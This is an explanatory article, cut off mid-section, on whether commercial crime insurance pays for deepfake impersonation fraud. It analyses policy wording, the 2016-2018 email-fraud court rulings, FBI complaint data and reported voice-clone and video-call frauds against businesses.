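# Will crime insurance pay for deepfake impersonation fraud? Judging a claim by the email-fraud precedents

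## Crime insurance and fraud by impersonation

Commercial crime insurance pays a business for its own money or property lost through listed crimes, such as theft by an employee, forgery or computer fraud. Fraud by impersonation fits the usual list poorly because an honest employee sends the money, believing that the request came from a colleague or a supplier, and the criminal doesn't have to break into anything. Between 2016 and 2018, courts in the United States and Canada decided several cases about whether crime policies cover such payments when the false request came by email. Criminals can now make the request with a deepfake, which is an image, video or audio (called a voice clone) made or altered with AI to imitate a real person.

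The email-fraud decisions of 2017, several of which insurers won, are only a partial guide to whether a crime policy would pay for deepfake impersonation fraud. Courts were already divided that summer, as Law360's *Travelers Win Deepens Divide Over Computer Fraud Coverage* (2017) reported, and a federal appeals court reversed one of the insurers' wins a year later, according to the summary in Justia's *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co* (2018). Insurers have also begun to sell separate "social engineering" cover for payments that a deceived employee makes willingly, usually with a low cap. A business that has bought this cover and met its conditions may find itself arguing with the insurer more about the amount of the payment than about whether it is owed one.

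Suppose an accounts employee at a manufacturer joins a video call with someone who looks and sounds like the company's finance chief, and on that person's orders has the bank send $2 million to an account that criminals control. The manufacturer's crime policy has a $5 million limit for computer and funds transfer fraud, but a $250,000 sublimit (a lower cap on one kind of loss) for social engineering. The policy also has a $50,000 retention, the first part of a loss, which the manufacturer bears itself. The insurer owes $1.95 million if the loss counts as computer fraud or funds transfer fraud, but at most $250,000 if it counts only as social engineering.

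### From the first message to the lost funds

The email version of this crime is business email compromise, in which a false or hijacked email leads a business to send money to a criminal. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise for the year, with reported losses of $3.05 billion. Wires and other bank transfers made up 86% of the payment methods these victims reported.

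In *Insurance Coverage for Business Email Compromise Losses*, two lawyers, Wright and Giannetti (2017), describe how criminals in many schemes study a company at length before emailing a request for money. They find out who pays the invoices, which projects have payments coming due, and what jargon and product names the staff use. They may send a phishing email whose link installs malware, then spend weeks or months reading about vendors, billing systems and the chief executive's writing style and travel plans. They time the request to look routine. It may come from a supposed supplier with new bank details, or from a supposed executive who needs a wire sent that day. The sender either controls the real email account or spoofs it, making the message look as if it came from that account. The employee believes the message, follows the company's normal steps and instructs the bank to send the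 money.

After that, speed matters. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 fraud incidents of various kinds, and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In one of the better outcomes, a city government in Oregon had wired more than $6 million to an account that the FBI had flagged a month earlier over another fraud. Because of that flag, the receiving bank raised the alarm and the city's bank recalled the wire. A business turns to its insurer for the money that nobody recovers.

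Fraudsters used telephone calls in these schemes well before voice cloning. In The Brick Warehouse v. Chubb, a 2017 Canadian case, the fraud began when a caller told the retailer's accounts department that he was a new employee at Toshiba, a supplier, according to a case note on Mondaq (2017). In Principle Solutions v. Ironshore, one of the American cases that Wright and Giannetti review, the caller posed as an outside lawyer. Both callers impersonated people whose voices the victim had no reason to know. With a voice clone, a criminal can also impersonate someone the employee knows, and a faked video call adds a familiar face. An employee who doubts an email may take a call from the boss as confirmation, and the criminal can now fake that call. Calling the boss back on a number already on file remains a much better check.

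In a deepfake fraud, as in an email fraud, the employee gives the bank a genuine order from a genuine account, with authority to do so. Most of the email cases were decided on that fact or on the steps leading up to it, which is why they are relevant to deepfake claims.

It is hard to tell how often deepfakes figure in these losses. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned AI. Those complaints reported $30.3 million in losses, about 1% of the total. Their average loss was about $224,000, against $123,000 for business email compromise as a whole, though a few large cases could account for the difference. The FBI applies its AI label when a complaint refers to AI, so the label misses cases where the victim never learns that a voice was synthetic. It also covers emails written by chatbots, so the number of deepfake cases could be higher or lower than 135.

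### How a crime policy is built

The June 2022 edition of the Insurance Services Office's *Commercial Crime Policy* (2021), a standard form drafted for insurers, is a useful model. Insurers may adopt such a form, change it or write their own, so a claim depends on the wording of the policy the business holds.

The form opens with its insuring agreements, clauses that each cover one kind of loss. They fall under eight headings, including employee theft, forgery, robbery, and computer and funds transfer fraud. A business has only the agreements for which its declarations, the page of policy details at the front, show a limit. The form does not cover crime or fraud in general, so a loss that fits none of the agreements is uninsured, even if it was clearly criminal.

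Exclusions remove losses that an insuring agreement would otherwise cover. Some, such as those for war and virtual currency, apply to the whole form. Others apply to a single agreement, so a policyholder who finds an exclusion that seems to bar a claim should first check which agreement it modifies.

The conditions in the Insurance Services Office form require the business to notify the insurer as soon as possible after discovering a loss, give a sworn proof of loss within 120 days, and bring any lawsuit within two years of discovery. For impersonation losses, the business must also make a reasonable effort to verify the request by some means other than email before paying.

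The insurer pays the part of a loss above the business's retention (which the form calls the "deductible"), up to the limit. If a loss fits more than one insuring agreement, the insurer pays no more than the largest available limit. This rule explains much of the litigation. The manufacturer with $250,000 of social engineering cover has a strong incentive to argue that its loss was also computer fraud, which has a limit of $5 million.

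Endorsements are additions to a policy that widen, narrow or otherwise change its cover. PropertyCasualty360's *Optional Crime and Fidelity Endorsements Part III* (2024) explains that an endorsement may add a whole insuring agreement, but that the rest of the policy still applies except where the endorsement alters it. Exclusions and notice duties elsewhere in the policy can therefore apply to a loss under the new cover.

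Standard wording has changed since the email cases. The 2006 edition of a standard crime form, reproduced in ePerils' *Commercial Crime Policy* (2016), goes directly from funds transfer fraud to money orders and counterfeit money. The 2022 form adds an agreement between the two, headed "Fraudulent Impersonation". A business whose policy has this agreement may therefore be reading a 2017 court decision about a policy with no clause on impostors.

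### Who must prove what, and how courts read unclear words

State law mainly governs American insurance contracts, and many states divide the burden of proof in a similar way. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that decided American Tooling, stated that under Michigan law the policyholder must prove that the policy covers the loss, and that if it does so, the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. The Ninth Circuit (2021) likewise put the burden of proving coverage on the policyholder under California law, in a dispute over a liability policy.

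The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing, as it may well be after a live call that nobody recorded. If the manufacturer's cover depends on a computer having caused the transfer, missing evidence of what the criminals did with a computer counts against the manufacturer, but if the question is whether an exclusion applies, it counts against the insurer.

Unclear wording tends to help the policyholder. California courts read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, and resolve doubts against the insurer, according to *Hotchalk Inc. v. Scottsdale Ins. Co* (2017), a summary by United Policyholders, which campaigns for policyholders. In two of the cases in Wright and Giannetti, policyholders won after courts found the wording ambiguous. In Owens, Schine & Nicola v. Travelers, a Connecticut court found the policy unclear about how much computer use amounts to computer fraud,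 and so did not require hacking. In Principle Solutions, the trial court found that a requirement of loss "resulting directly" from a fraudulent instruction was ambiguous.

But the rule helps only if a judge accepts that the words can reasonably have both meanings. In Apache v. Great American, the Fifth Circuit declined to treat computer fraud cover as cover for fraud in general just because an email was part of the scheme. Judges have disagreed about whether much the same wording is ambiguous, so a policyholder cannot count on this rule alone.

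### Crime policies and cyber policies

Cyber insurance is often a poor place to claim for money lost through a faked video call. *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026) points out that many standard cyber policies exclude social engineering losses and fraudulent transfers, because their underwriters expect crime insurance to cover them. Cyber policies typically cover events such as ransomware instead. The Insurance Services Office crime form leaves such events to cyber policies, excluding the costs of a data breach and, with narrow exceptions, payments in response to ransomware.

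Where a cyber policy does cover such transfers, the sublimit is often $250,000 or less, and the retention can be larger than the sublimit. DeField and colleagues give the example of $100,000 of cover with a $1 million retention. Under those terms, the manufacturer would collect $100,000 on its $2 million loss, but a business that lost $900,000 would collect nothing because its loss is below the retention.

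The two policies can also overlap, or leave a gap where each insurer argues that the other should cover the loss. The law firm Ward and Smith's guide, *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy*, therefore advises a victim to notify both insurers promptly, which seems sensible because a second notice takes little effort.

Commentators have also confused the two kinds of policy. Adriano's *Court rules social engineering attacks not covered under cyber policy* presented The Brick as a decision about a cyber policy. The case concerned a crime policy, and the Ontario Bar Association's *Much Ado About Nothing* gave the absence of a cyber policy as one reason the case meant less for the Canadian cyber market than some had said. The email precedents concern the wording of crime policies, so they apply to a cyber policy only to the extent that its wording matches.

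### What the insurers won on in 2017

Insurers that won in the 2017 cases did so mostly because courts held that the policy had never covered the loss. Those courts had no need to apply a "social engineering exclusion", though accounts of the cases can give the impression that they did.

In Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal, an accounting firm wired a client's funds, acting on a fraudster's emails. The appeals court held that none of the relevant provisions covered the loss (Sistrunk, 2017, *Accountant's Loss In Email Scam Not Covered, 9th Circ. Says*). The Brick's claim failed because its own employee had instructed the bank. Kratz (2018), in *Cybersecurity*, reads both cases as depending on the victim's knowledge or consent under funds transfer fraud cover. The trial judge in American Tooling found no "direct loss" that a computer had "directly caused", but the appeals court later reversed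 that ruling. Wright and Giannetti report one insurer win that rested on an exclusion, Aqua Star v. Travelers, but that exclusion concerned data entered by a person with authority to use the computer system and did not mention social engineering.

A policyholder who loses on the insuring agreement has failed to prove its own part of the case, so the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly does not help it. Removing an exclusion at renewal would not help either, because the policy did not grant the cover in the first place.

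The common description is, however, more accurate for newer forms. The 2022 Insurance Services Office form applies a "Fraudulent Instructions" exclusion to its computer and funds transfer fraud cover, aimed at losses from acting on an instruction that proves to be fraudulent. Under that wording, a deepfake claim could fail because of the exclusion, even in a court that would have ruled for the policyholder in 2017.

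### Whose loss is it?

In one sense, "losses from AI developers' customers" means losses suffered by businesses that happen to buy AI services. The manufacturer may well pay for a chatbot or a coding assistant, but that purchase has no bearing on its claim, since a company that had never bought an AI product could lose $2 million in the same way.

The phrase can also mean losses that an AI developer's users cause to other people, as when a criminal uses a commercial tool to clone the finance chief's voice. The developer's responsibility for that harm is a matter for liability law and the developer's own liability insurance. The manufacturer's crime policy concerns the manufacturer's loss. The Insurance Services Office form is "for your benefit only" and gives no rights to anyone else, so the manufacturer could not claim on a developer's crime policy written on those terms.

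The tool used to make the fake usually doesn't matter either. Under the same form's impersonation cover, the false instruction may arrive by email, text message, telephone "or other electronic means", and the test is whether an impostor issued it. Endorsements can be narrower. Ward and Smith warn that some define social engineering fraud in a way that excludes voice deepfakes or manipulated video. A business with that wording could be covered for a forged email from its finance chief but not for a forged call.

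## Establishing how the fake voice or video led to the payment

A claim has to start with a precise account of how the criminal reached the employee and what happened between that contact and the payment, because one endorsement may cover a forged call and another only a forged email. These frauds often involve several messages over several channels, and the fake voice or face may appear in only one message.

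### Six facts to settle first

The table lists the facts that matter most, the records likely to prove them, and the parts of a policy that they affect.

| Fact | Useful records | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the criminal imitated | Messages, meeting invitation, employee's statement | Social engineering cover, which may list the people whose impersonation it covers |
| Which channel carried each message | Email headers, telephone records, meeting logs, saved voicemail | Computer fraud cover, which depends on the use of a computer; the kinds of instruction that social engineering cover accepts |
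| Who instructed the bank | Bank portal logs, signed wire forms | Funds transfer fraud cover; exclusions for authorized users and for voluntary parting (handing over property willingly because of a trick) |
| Whether anyone broke into a system | Sign-in records, forensic report | Computer fraud cover; any cyber policy |
| What checks employees made before paying | Call logs, written notes, approval records | Verification conditions; answers on the insurance application |
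| When the money became unrecoverable | Recall request, replies from the banks, report to the FBI | The requirement of a direct loss (one that follows closely enough from its cause); the size of the loss |

An email leaves a copy, but a live call may leave only a log entry and the employee's memory, which makes it harder to prove how the fraudster reached the employee. The business should save the invitation, chat messages, participant list and any voicemail before they are automatically deleted, and write down what the employee remembers the same day. It should also record whether the call came over the ordinary telephone network, an internet calling app or a video meeting, because a policy that requires the use of a computer may treat these differently.

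If the policy requires only that an impostor gave the instruction, as the Insurance Services Office form does, the business doesn't need to prove that AI made the voice. Proof matters more where an endorsement excludes deepfakes, and either side may find it hard to get. Ucar, in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that deepfake detection tools give only probabilities and that the benchmarks for comparing them are immature. Ucar runs a company that sells security training and so has an interest in playing down detection software, but the warning seems reasonable. A tool's score on a compressed recording of a meeting is unlikely to settle a dispute by itself.

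The bank's records should show whose login entered the payment and whose approved it. If genuine employees did both, the business is in much the same position as the policyholders in the email cases. But a criminal can also use a fake call to get a password or one-time code, then enter the payment without an employee's help. That loss is much closer to ordinary hacking, although the accounts department may at first describe both kinds of loss as a payment made after a fake call from the finance chief.

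For the same reason, the business should have its systems checked for a break-in even when the fraud seems to have involved only conversation. A criminal who knew which deal was pending, or which executive was on a plane, may have been reading the company's email. In a court that requires hacking, a policyholder has little to argue without evidence of an intrusion, although finding one does not prove that it caused the transfer.

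Records of any checks need the same care. *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* (Hinton, 2026) points out that an insurer can read a documented callback procedure but cannot tell whether an employee found a voice convincing. A note of the number dialed, the time and the person who answered is therefore better evidence than the employee's assurance that the face looked right, particularly under a policy that makes verification a condition of coverage.

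Wired money can sometimes be recovered. The FBI advises victims to immediately ask their bank for a recall and any indemnification documents the banks require, and to file a complaint with full transaction details, whatever the amount. The bureau can then ask banks to freeze the funds, including money that has moved to a second account. In August 2025, it helped home buyers who had wired more than $449,000 to an impostor. Their lawyers had already contacted the receiving bank without success, but the full amount was still in the account when the FBI asked for a freeze.

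A recall is still worth trying when the money has gone abroad. International cases were about 8% of those in which the FBI sought a freeze in 2025, but they accounted for a quarter of the money frozen. The business should find out when the money left the first receiving account, as well as when its own bank sent it. Any money recovered reduces the loss, and an insurer that disputes whether the loss was "direct" may rely on events between the deception and the final disappearance of the funds.

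### Three attacks

A British energy company lost €220,000 in 2019 after criminals used a cloned voice to imitate a chief executive on a telephone call. Press accounts at the time said that the head of the British business took the call and that the imitated executive ran its German parent. If an endorsement covers impersonation only of the policyholder's own executives, an insurer could argue that an executive of the parent does not count.

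Press reports also said that the energy company's insurer paid the claim. Even if that is true, the payment is weak evidence of what other insurers owe. It does not show which clause the insurer applied or whether the policy resembled a North American crime form, and an insurer may pay a fairly small claim because disputing it would cost more. No court interpreted the policy, so the case is useful mainly as early evidence that a cloned voice on the telephone could be enough to induce a transfer.

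The fraud on Arup, an engineering firm, was about a hundred times larger. In January 2024 criminals impersonated company executives in a video conference with an employee in Hong Kong, who then sent about $25 million in 15 payments, according to Ucar. Arup said later that year that the fraud had not compromised its internal systems. On those facts, a computer fraud claim would have to rest on the criminals' use of computers to stage the deception, since they did not break into Arup's systems.

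Another issue is whether a policy would treat the 15 payments as one loss or 15. A claims handler would also want to know the time of each payment and of any contact between payments, in case the employee had reason for doubt before the last one. Arup does not appear to have disclosed whether it had insurance for the loss or made a claim.

The third case is an indictment of three men that federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed on November 5, 2026, over a scheme that allegedly took more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists losses for six victims, ranging from about $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. The other four victims are two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a pet food company. The six losses add up to about $32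 million, a quarter of the alleged total.

In the alleged scheme, an employee, often in the accounting department, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The criminals then phoned or video-called the employee, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and explained where to wire the money. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the group approached thousands of companies. According to prosecutors, one defendant mainly played British lawyers and worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

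In this version of the fraud, the deepfake and the payment instruction can come from different impostors. The fake chief executive wins the employee's trust, and the fake lawyer supplies the bank details, perhaps using only a telephone and a script. Suppose an endorsement covers instructions from someone posing as an executive or a supplier. The insurer might say that the instruction came from a supposed outside lawyer, who is neither. The business would answer that the employee acted on the lawyer's instruction only because the "chief executive" had said to follow it. That answer seems better to me as a matter of common sense, but it depends on showing exactly what each impostor said.

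*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes a failed attempt at a New York investment firm. In October 2024 an employee received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a confidential deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee authorized a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it. Although the deception had worked on the employee, the firm lost nothing on the transfer, so it had no stolen money to claim for.

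Where payments did go through, the money allegedly went to accounts in at least nine countries, including Spain, Singapore and China, before the group converted it into cryptocurrency (Li, 2026, *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*). A victim should record that it sent ordinary money and that the criminals converted it afterwards, because this order may matter if the policy excludes losses of virtual currency.

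No court has tested these allegations. Authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the three men between June and September 2026, and the men were awaiting extradition in early November. It is not publicly known which victims had insurance for these losses, or whether any insurer has paid.

### How common these frauds are

The FBI counts complaints that victims choose to file. Complaints of business email compromise rose by about 16% between 2024 and 2025, and reported losses rose by 10%. The figures can't show a trend for AI-related complaints because the bureau did not record its "AI Related" label in earlier years.

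Across all crimes, 22,364 complaints in 2025 carried that label, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams made up $632 million of those losses, so the total is a poor guide to the risk for a company's accounts department. The 135 complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI are more relevant. That count may omit some telephone frauds, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, and its "phishing/spoofing" type includes deceptive calls.

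The New York indictment suggests that the $30.3 million reported in those 135 complaints is too low. Prosecutors allege that one group took more than four times that amount in about 20 months. The comparison is rough because some victims were outside the United States and some thefts fell outside 2025.

Gartner surveyed 297 senior cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2026. Of these, 41% reported at least one social engineering incident involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% reported one on a video call. *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) gives the period as the previous 12 months. Email attacks were still more common, with 79% reporting phishing or business email compromise.

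Hinton points out that Gartner's percentages include detected attempts as well as successful frauds. A company whose employee hung up on a fake chief executive counts the same as one that lost $10 million. So the 41% is the share of organizations that noticed an attack, and it shouldn't be read as the chance of a loss or an insurance claim.

Gartner's surveys don't show a clear increase either. A year earlier, 44% of the 302 cybersecurity leaders it surveyed reported deepfake incidents on audio calls and 36% on video calls, according to ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate*. With samples of about 300, a change from 44% to 41% could easily be chance, and the two surveys may have asked the question differently.

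*Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes another survey, in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organization had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year, and a quarter of victims had lost more than $1 million. The incident figure includes suspected cases, which helps explain why it is so much higher than Gartner's. The loss figure is more relevant to a business choosing its cover, because a loss above $1 million is more than four times a $250,000 sublimit. Each of the six losses listed in the New York case is more than ten times that sublimit.

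### The manufacturer's loss

The manufacturer's case is invented, but its facts are typical of this kind of fraud. At 9:40 on a Tuesday morning, the accounts employee receives an email that appears to come from the finance chief but was sent from a look-alike address outside the company. The email asks for help with a confidential acquisition and contains a link to a video meeting.

The employee joins the video call at 10:15 on a company laptop and spends 12 minutes with what seems to be the finance chief. The criminals have built the face and voice from recordings of the real finance chief's public talks. The impostor tells the employee to pay $2 million before noon. A few minutes after the call, the bank details arrive by email from the look-alike address.

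The employee enters the payment in the bank's online portal. A colleague authorized to approve payments then releases it from a separate login, relying on what the employee said about the meeting. Neither of them calls the finance chief on the number in the company directory, because the employee considers the video meeting enough confirmation. The bank sends the money at 11:30 to an account at another American bank. By 3:00 that afternoon, the criminals have moved all of it abroad and converted it into cryptocurrency.

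On Wednesday morning the employee mentions the acquisition to the real finance chief, who knows nothing about it. That same day the manufacturer calls its bank, files a complaint with the FBI and notifies its insurer, but the attempt to recall the money recovers nothing. The manufacturer loses the full $2 million, all of which was its own money.

A forensic firm later finds no sign that anyone broke into the manufacturer's email, its network or its account on the bank's portal. According to the meeting service's log, a guest joined under the finance chief's name from an outside account. Nobody recorded the call, so the employee's statement and the two emails are the only evidence of what the impostor looked like and said.

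## Testing the loss against computer fraud cover

The manufacturer wants its $2 million loss to count as computer fraud, which is covered up to $5 million. Whether it does depends on a few words that judges have interpreted in opposite ways. Travelers used a common version of this wording in the policy it sold to American Tooling Center, a Michigan toolmaker.

The policy covered a "direct loss" of money "directly caused by Computer Fraud". Computer fraud, in turn, meant "the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer" when the money went from the premises of the business or its bank to a person or place outside. The policyholder therefore had to prove four things:

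1. Someone used a computer.
2. That use fraudulently caused a transfer of money.
3. The business suffered a direct loss.
4. The computer fraud directly caused that loss.

The definition doesn't mention hacking or specify whose computer the criminal must use. Policyholders conclude that the criminal's own computer is enough. Insurers answer that computer fraud can't include every fraud in which the criminal used a computer.

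### One fraud, two rulings

American Tooling Center made stamping dies for the car industry and outsourced some of the work to a Chinese company, YiFeng. In March 2015 its treasurer emailed YiFeng to ask for all outstanding invoices. A criminal somehow intercepted the message and replied from the look-alike domain "yifeng-rnould", in which "rn" replaced the "m" of "mould".

The impostor wrote that the company should pay into a different account because of an audit. YiFeng had changed its bank details once before, and American Tooling Center had no procedure for verifying such changes. A week later the impostor claimed that new provincial bank rules had blocked the payment, and supplied another account. The impostor used the same story to get two more payments. For each payment, staff checked that YiFeng had finished the work then due, the treasurer typed the account details into the bank's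 portal, and a colleague approved the wire from a separate computer. By the time the real YiFeng asked for its money, the company had sent the impostor $834,107.76.

Travelers refused to pay and won in federal trial court in the Eastern District of Michigan on August 1, 2017, in *American Tooling Center v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*. The judge took "direct" to mean immediate, with nothing intervening. Between the emails and the wires, employees had checked production milestones, authorized the payments and sent them without verifying the new account, so the judge found that the loss was not direct. The judge also held that the emails were not a use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer, because nobody had hacked the company's system and the company itself had authorized the wires.

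The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling on July 13, 2018, in *American Tooling Center v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (Moore, 2018). Travelers had argued that American Tooling already owed the money to YiFeng, so it suffered a loss only later, when it agreed to pay YiFeng about half of the debt a second time. Judge Moore compared the fraud to a thief snatching a five-dollar bill as its owner is about to hand it to a creditor, which plainly causes the owner a loss even though the owner owed the money.

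Travelers had also argued that the fraud must make a computer do something. Moore found no such requirement in the definition. The impostor had used a computer to send emails that caused the company to transfer money. If Travelers had wanted to cover only hacking, it could have written a narrower definition, as other insurers had. Moore treated the steps that the trial judge had considered interruptions as part of the fraud, since they were "all induced by the fraudulent email". The court also rejected three exclusions, and American Tooling Center won outright.

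Moore's reading of "computer fraud" is more convincing, because a court that requires hacking has to add a word to the policy. The ruling is easier to attack on whether the loss was direct. Travelers (2018) asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had left unclear whether a looser standard of causation from injury law now applied to crime policies. Moore had said that the loss was direct whether "direct" meant immediate or proximate, so there was no need to choose. But it is hard to call a loss immediate when two employees had to check, enter and approve each payment. A judge in another state might accept the rest of the opinion and disagree on that point.

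In a case brought by Ernst & Haas, a management company, the Ninth Circuit followed the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit's Fraudulent Payments Coverage Ruling Has Implications for Cyber Insurance Purchasers* (2022). An employee had sent $200,000 after receiving a fraudulent invoice that seemed to come from a superior. The court rejected the insurer's argument that the transfer resulted from the employee's instruction to the bank.

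### Four cases with other facts

In the Fifth Circuit's *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), a woman claiming to represent Petrofac, a supplier to the oil company Apache, telephoned an Apache employee in Scotland and asked for a change to Petrofac's bank details. The employee asked for the request on letterhead. A week later a letter arrived, attached to an email from "petrofacltd.com", although Petrofac's real domain was "petrofac.com". An employee called the number on the forged letterhead and concluded that the request was genuine. Apache sent about $7 million to the criminals and put its loss, after recoveries, at about $2.4 million. Apache won in the trial court, but the Fifth Circuit ruled for the insurer because the email was "merely incidental" to payments that Apache had authorized.

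In *Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case that did not involve impersonation, Pestmaster had let a payroll contractor withdraw money to pay Pestmaster's payroll taxes, and the contractor kept the money. The court read "fraudulently cause a transfer" as requiring an unauthorized transfer, so the computer fraud cover did not apply to withdrawals that Pestmaster had authorized. The court sent only a dispute over $11,991.89 in allegedly unauthorized withdrawals back to the trial court.

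In *InComm Holdings, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Company* (Northern District of Georgia, 2017), the fraud involved telephones and computers but no deceived employee. InComm sold vouchers that customers could redeem by phone to load money onto debit cards. Fraudsters found that they could redeem the same voucher repeatedly by making two calls at once to its automated system. They did so 25,553 times, costing InComm more than $11 million. The district court ruled for the insurer on two grounds, but the appeals court upheld the result on only one of them, that the loss was not direct.

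The fraud on Medidata, which provides services for clinical trials, was much like the deepfake scheme in the New York indictment, with a fake executive and a fake lawyer. Judge Carter (2017), in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co*, describes how an accounts payable employee received an email that displayed the president's name, address and picture. It mentioned a confidential acquisition and told the employee to help a lawyer named Michael Meyer. "Meyer" telephoned the same day and demanded a wire. The employee asked for an email from the president and approval from two senior colleagues. All three then received an email from the "president", and they sent $4,770,226. A second wire failed two days later because one approver noticed a suspicious reply address.

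Medidata won in July 2017, less than two weeks before American Tooling Center lost. The Second Circuit affirmed the result in *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018) and, according to the law firm Hunton, then refused the insurer's request to reconsider. In Apache, the Fifth Circuit denied both the policyholder's request to reconsider and the insurer's request to publish the opinion, according to Robins Kaplan's *Phishing Scam Is Not Covered Computer Fraud Under Commercial Crime Policy*.

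| Case | Main wording | Channel | Result | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Tooling Center | "Direct loss" that the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer "directly caused" | Emails from a look-alike domain | Insurer won in 2017; policyholder won on appeal in 2018 | Ninth Circuit followed its reasoning in 2022 |
| Apache | Loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer" | Phone call, email with forged letter, callback to a number on that letter | Policyholder won in 2015; insurer won on appeal in 2016 | Fifth Circuit refused to reconsider or publish it |
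| Pestmaster | Use of any computer to "fraudulently cause a transfer" | Contractor's authorized access to the bank account | Insurer won in 2014 and, for authorized transfers, on appeal in 2016 | Ninth Circuit refused in 2022 to extend it to an impostor's emails |
| InComm | Same as Apache | Calls to an automated telephone system | Insurer won in 2017 and on appeal in 2018 | Appeals court rejected the trial judge's view that the callers had not used a computer |
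| Medidata | "Direct loss" from fraudulent entry of data into a computer system, or change to its data | Spoofed emails and calls from a fake lawyer | Policyholder won in 2017 and on appeal in 2018 | Second Circuit refused to reconsider it |

The Sixth Circuit published its opinion in American Tooling Center as a precedent. The other four appeals decisions were unpublished or summary decisions, which later judges may find persuasive but generally need not follow. Federal courts decided all five cases under state law, and a state's own supreme court could read the same words differently.

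Human impostors telephoned the victims in two of the cases, Apache and Medidata, and the courts reached opposite results. The criminals also sent emails in both cases, and the judges focused on the emails. None of these courts had to decide a claim in which a voice on the telephone was the only deception.

The order of the messages did matter. In Apache the call came first and the employee asked for something in writing, so the Fifth Circuit thought that Apache had arguably "invited the computer-use" on which it based its claim. Carter distinguished Medidata because its fraud began with an uninvited email. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since Medidata's employee also insisted on an email before sending any money. Still, a business has reason to establish whether a deepfake fraud began with a call or, as the manufacturer's did, with an email.

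### When a telephone call uses a computer

The two InComm courts disagreed about this. The trial judge started from dictionaries, which define a computer as a programmable device that can store, retrieve and process data, and a telephone as an instrument for transmitting voices. "A 'telephone' is not a 'computer'", the judge concluded. The callers had used telephones, and there was no evidence that they knew a computer was answering.

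In *Interactive Communications International, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Co.* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit thought that the judge had asked the wrong question. It reasoned that the fraudsters had used both phones and computers, because they had operated InComm's eight computers through their phones. To use something is to employ it to achieve an end, and the policy did not require the fraudsters to know that they were using a computer.

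This helps less than it may seem with a cloned voice on an ordinary telephone line, because the criminal is talking to a person, while InComm's callers were operating a computer at the other end of the line. A policyholder could point out that a smartphone fits the trial judge's own definition of a computer. The Fifth Circuit remarked in Apache that the line between computers and telephones had already blurred by 2012, when the insurer issued that policy. But the court reasoned that because almost every fraud now involves some computer-aided communication, the cover cannot extend to all of them. For a fraud committed entirely over an ordinary telephone, the policyholder's best argument is probably about the software that produced the voice.

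An internet call is easier to fit within computer fraud cover. If the criminal calls from an app on a laptop, a computer sends the false message, just as it did in American Tooling Center. It would be odd to treat the same lie from the same laptop as computer fraud when typed but not when spoken. A dedicated desk phone that runs over the internet leaves more room for dispute, especially if the judge relies on dictionary definitions.

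A faked video meeting should pass this test almost anywhere, because the criminal needs a computer to send the video and the manufacturer's employee received it on a company laptop. The insurer's main objections concern what that computer use caused.

### Whether making the fake is enough

Cloning a voice requires a computer, whatever kind of phone line carries the call. This should satisfy "the use of any computer" on the wording alone. The Sixth Circuit accepted that the impostor's own computer counted, and the Eleventh Circuit's reading of "use" applies to cloning software as well as it does to a telephone system.

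The insurer can reply that this argument would make too many frauds count as computer fraud. Someone who types a false invoice, prints it and mails it has also used a computer, but few people would call that computer fraud. The judges in Pestmaster and Apache also worried that computer fraud cover would become cover for fraud in general. A court could avoid this by requiring that the deception reach the victim by computer, not just that the fraudster used a computer to prepare it. American Tooling Center's impostor used a computer for both preparation and delivery, so Moore did not need to separate them.

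That reply is weaker against a live voice clone. The false invoice would have worked about as well typed on a typewriter, but most criminals cannot speak in the finance chief's voice without software. During a live call, the software also runs while the employee listens, so preparation and delivery happen together. A cloned voicemail made the day before is closer to the printed invoice.

This argument is also harder to prove. The policyholder has to show that software made the voice, and if the call wasn't recorded, the evidence is the same whether the caller used a voice clone or was a talented mimic. A claim based on how the message traveled needs only an email or a meeting log. The manufacturer has both, so it should rely mainly on them and use the software argument as a backup.

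### Payments that employees authorized

The manufacturer's employees entered and approved the payment themselves. If "fraudulently cause a transfer" requires an unauthorized transfer, as the Ninth Circuit held in Pestmaster, the claim appears to fail.

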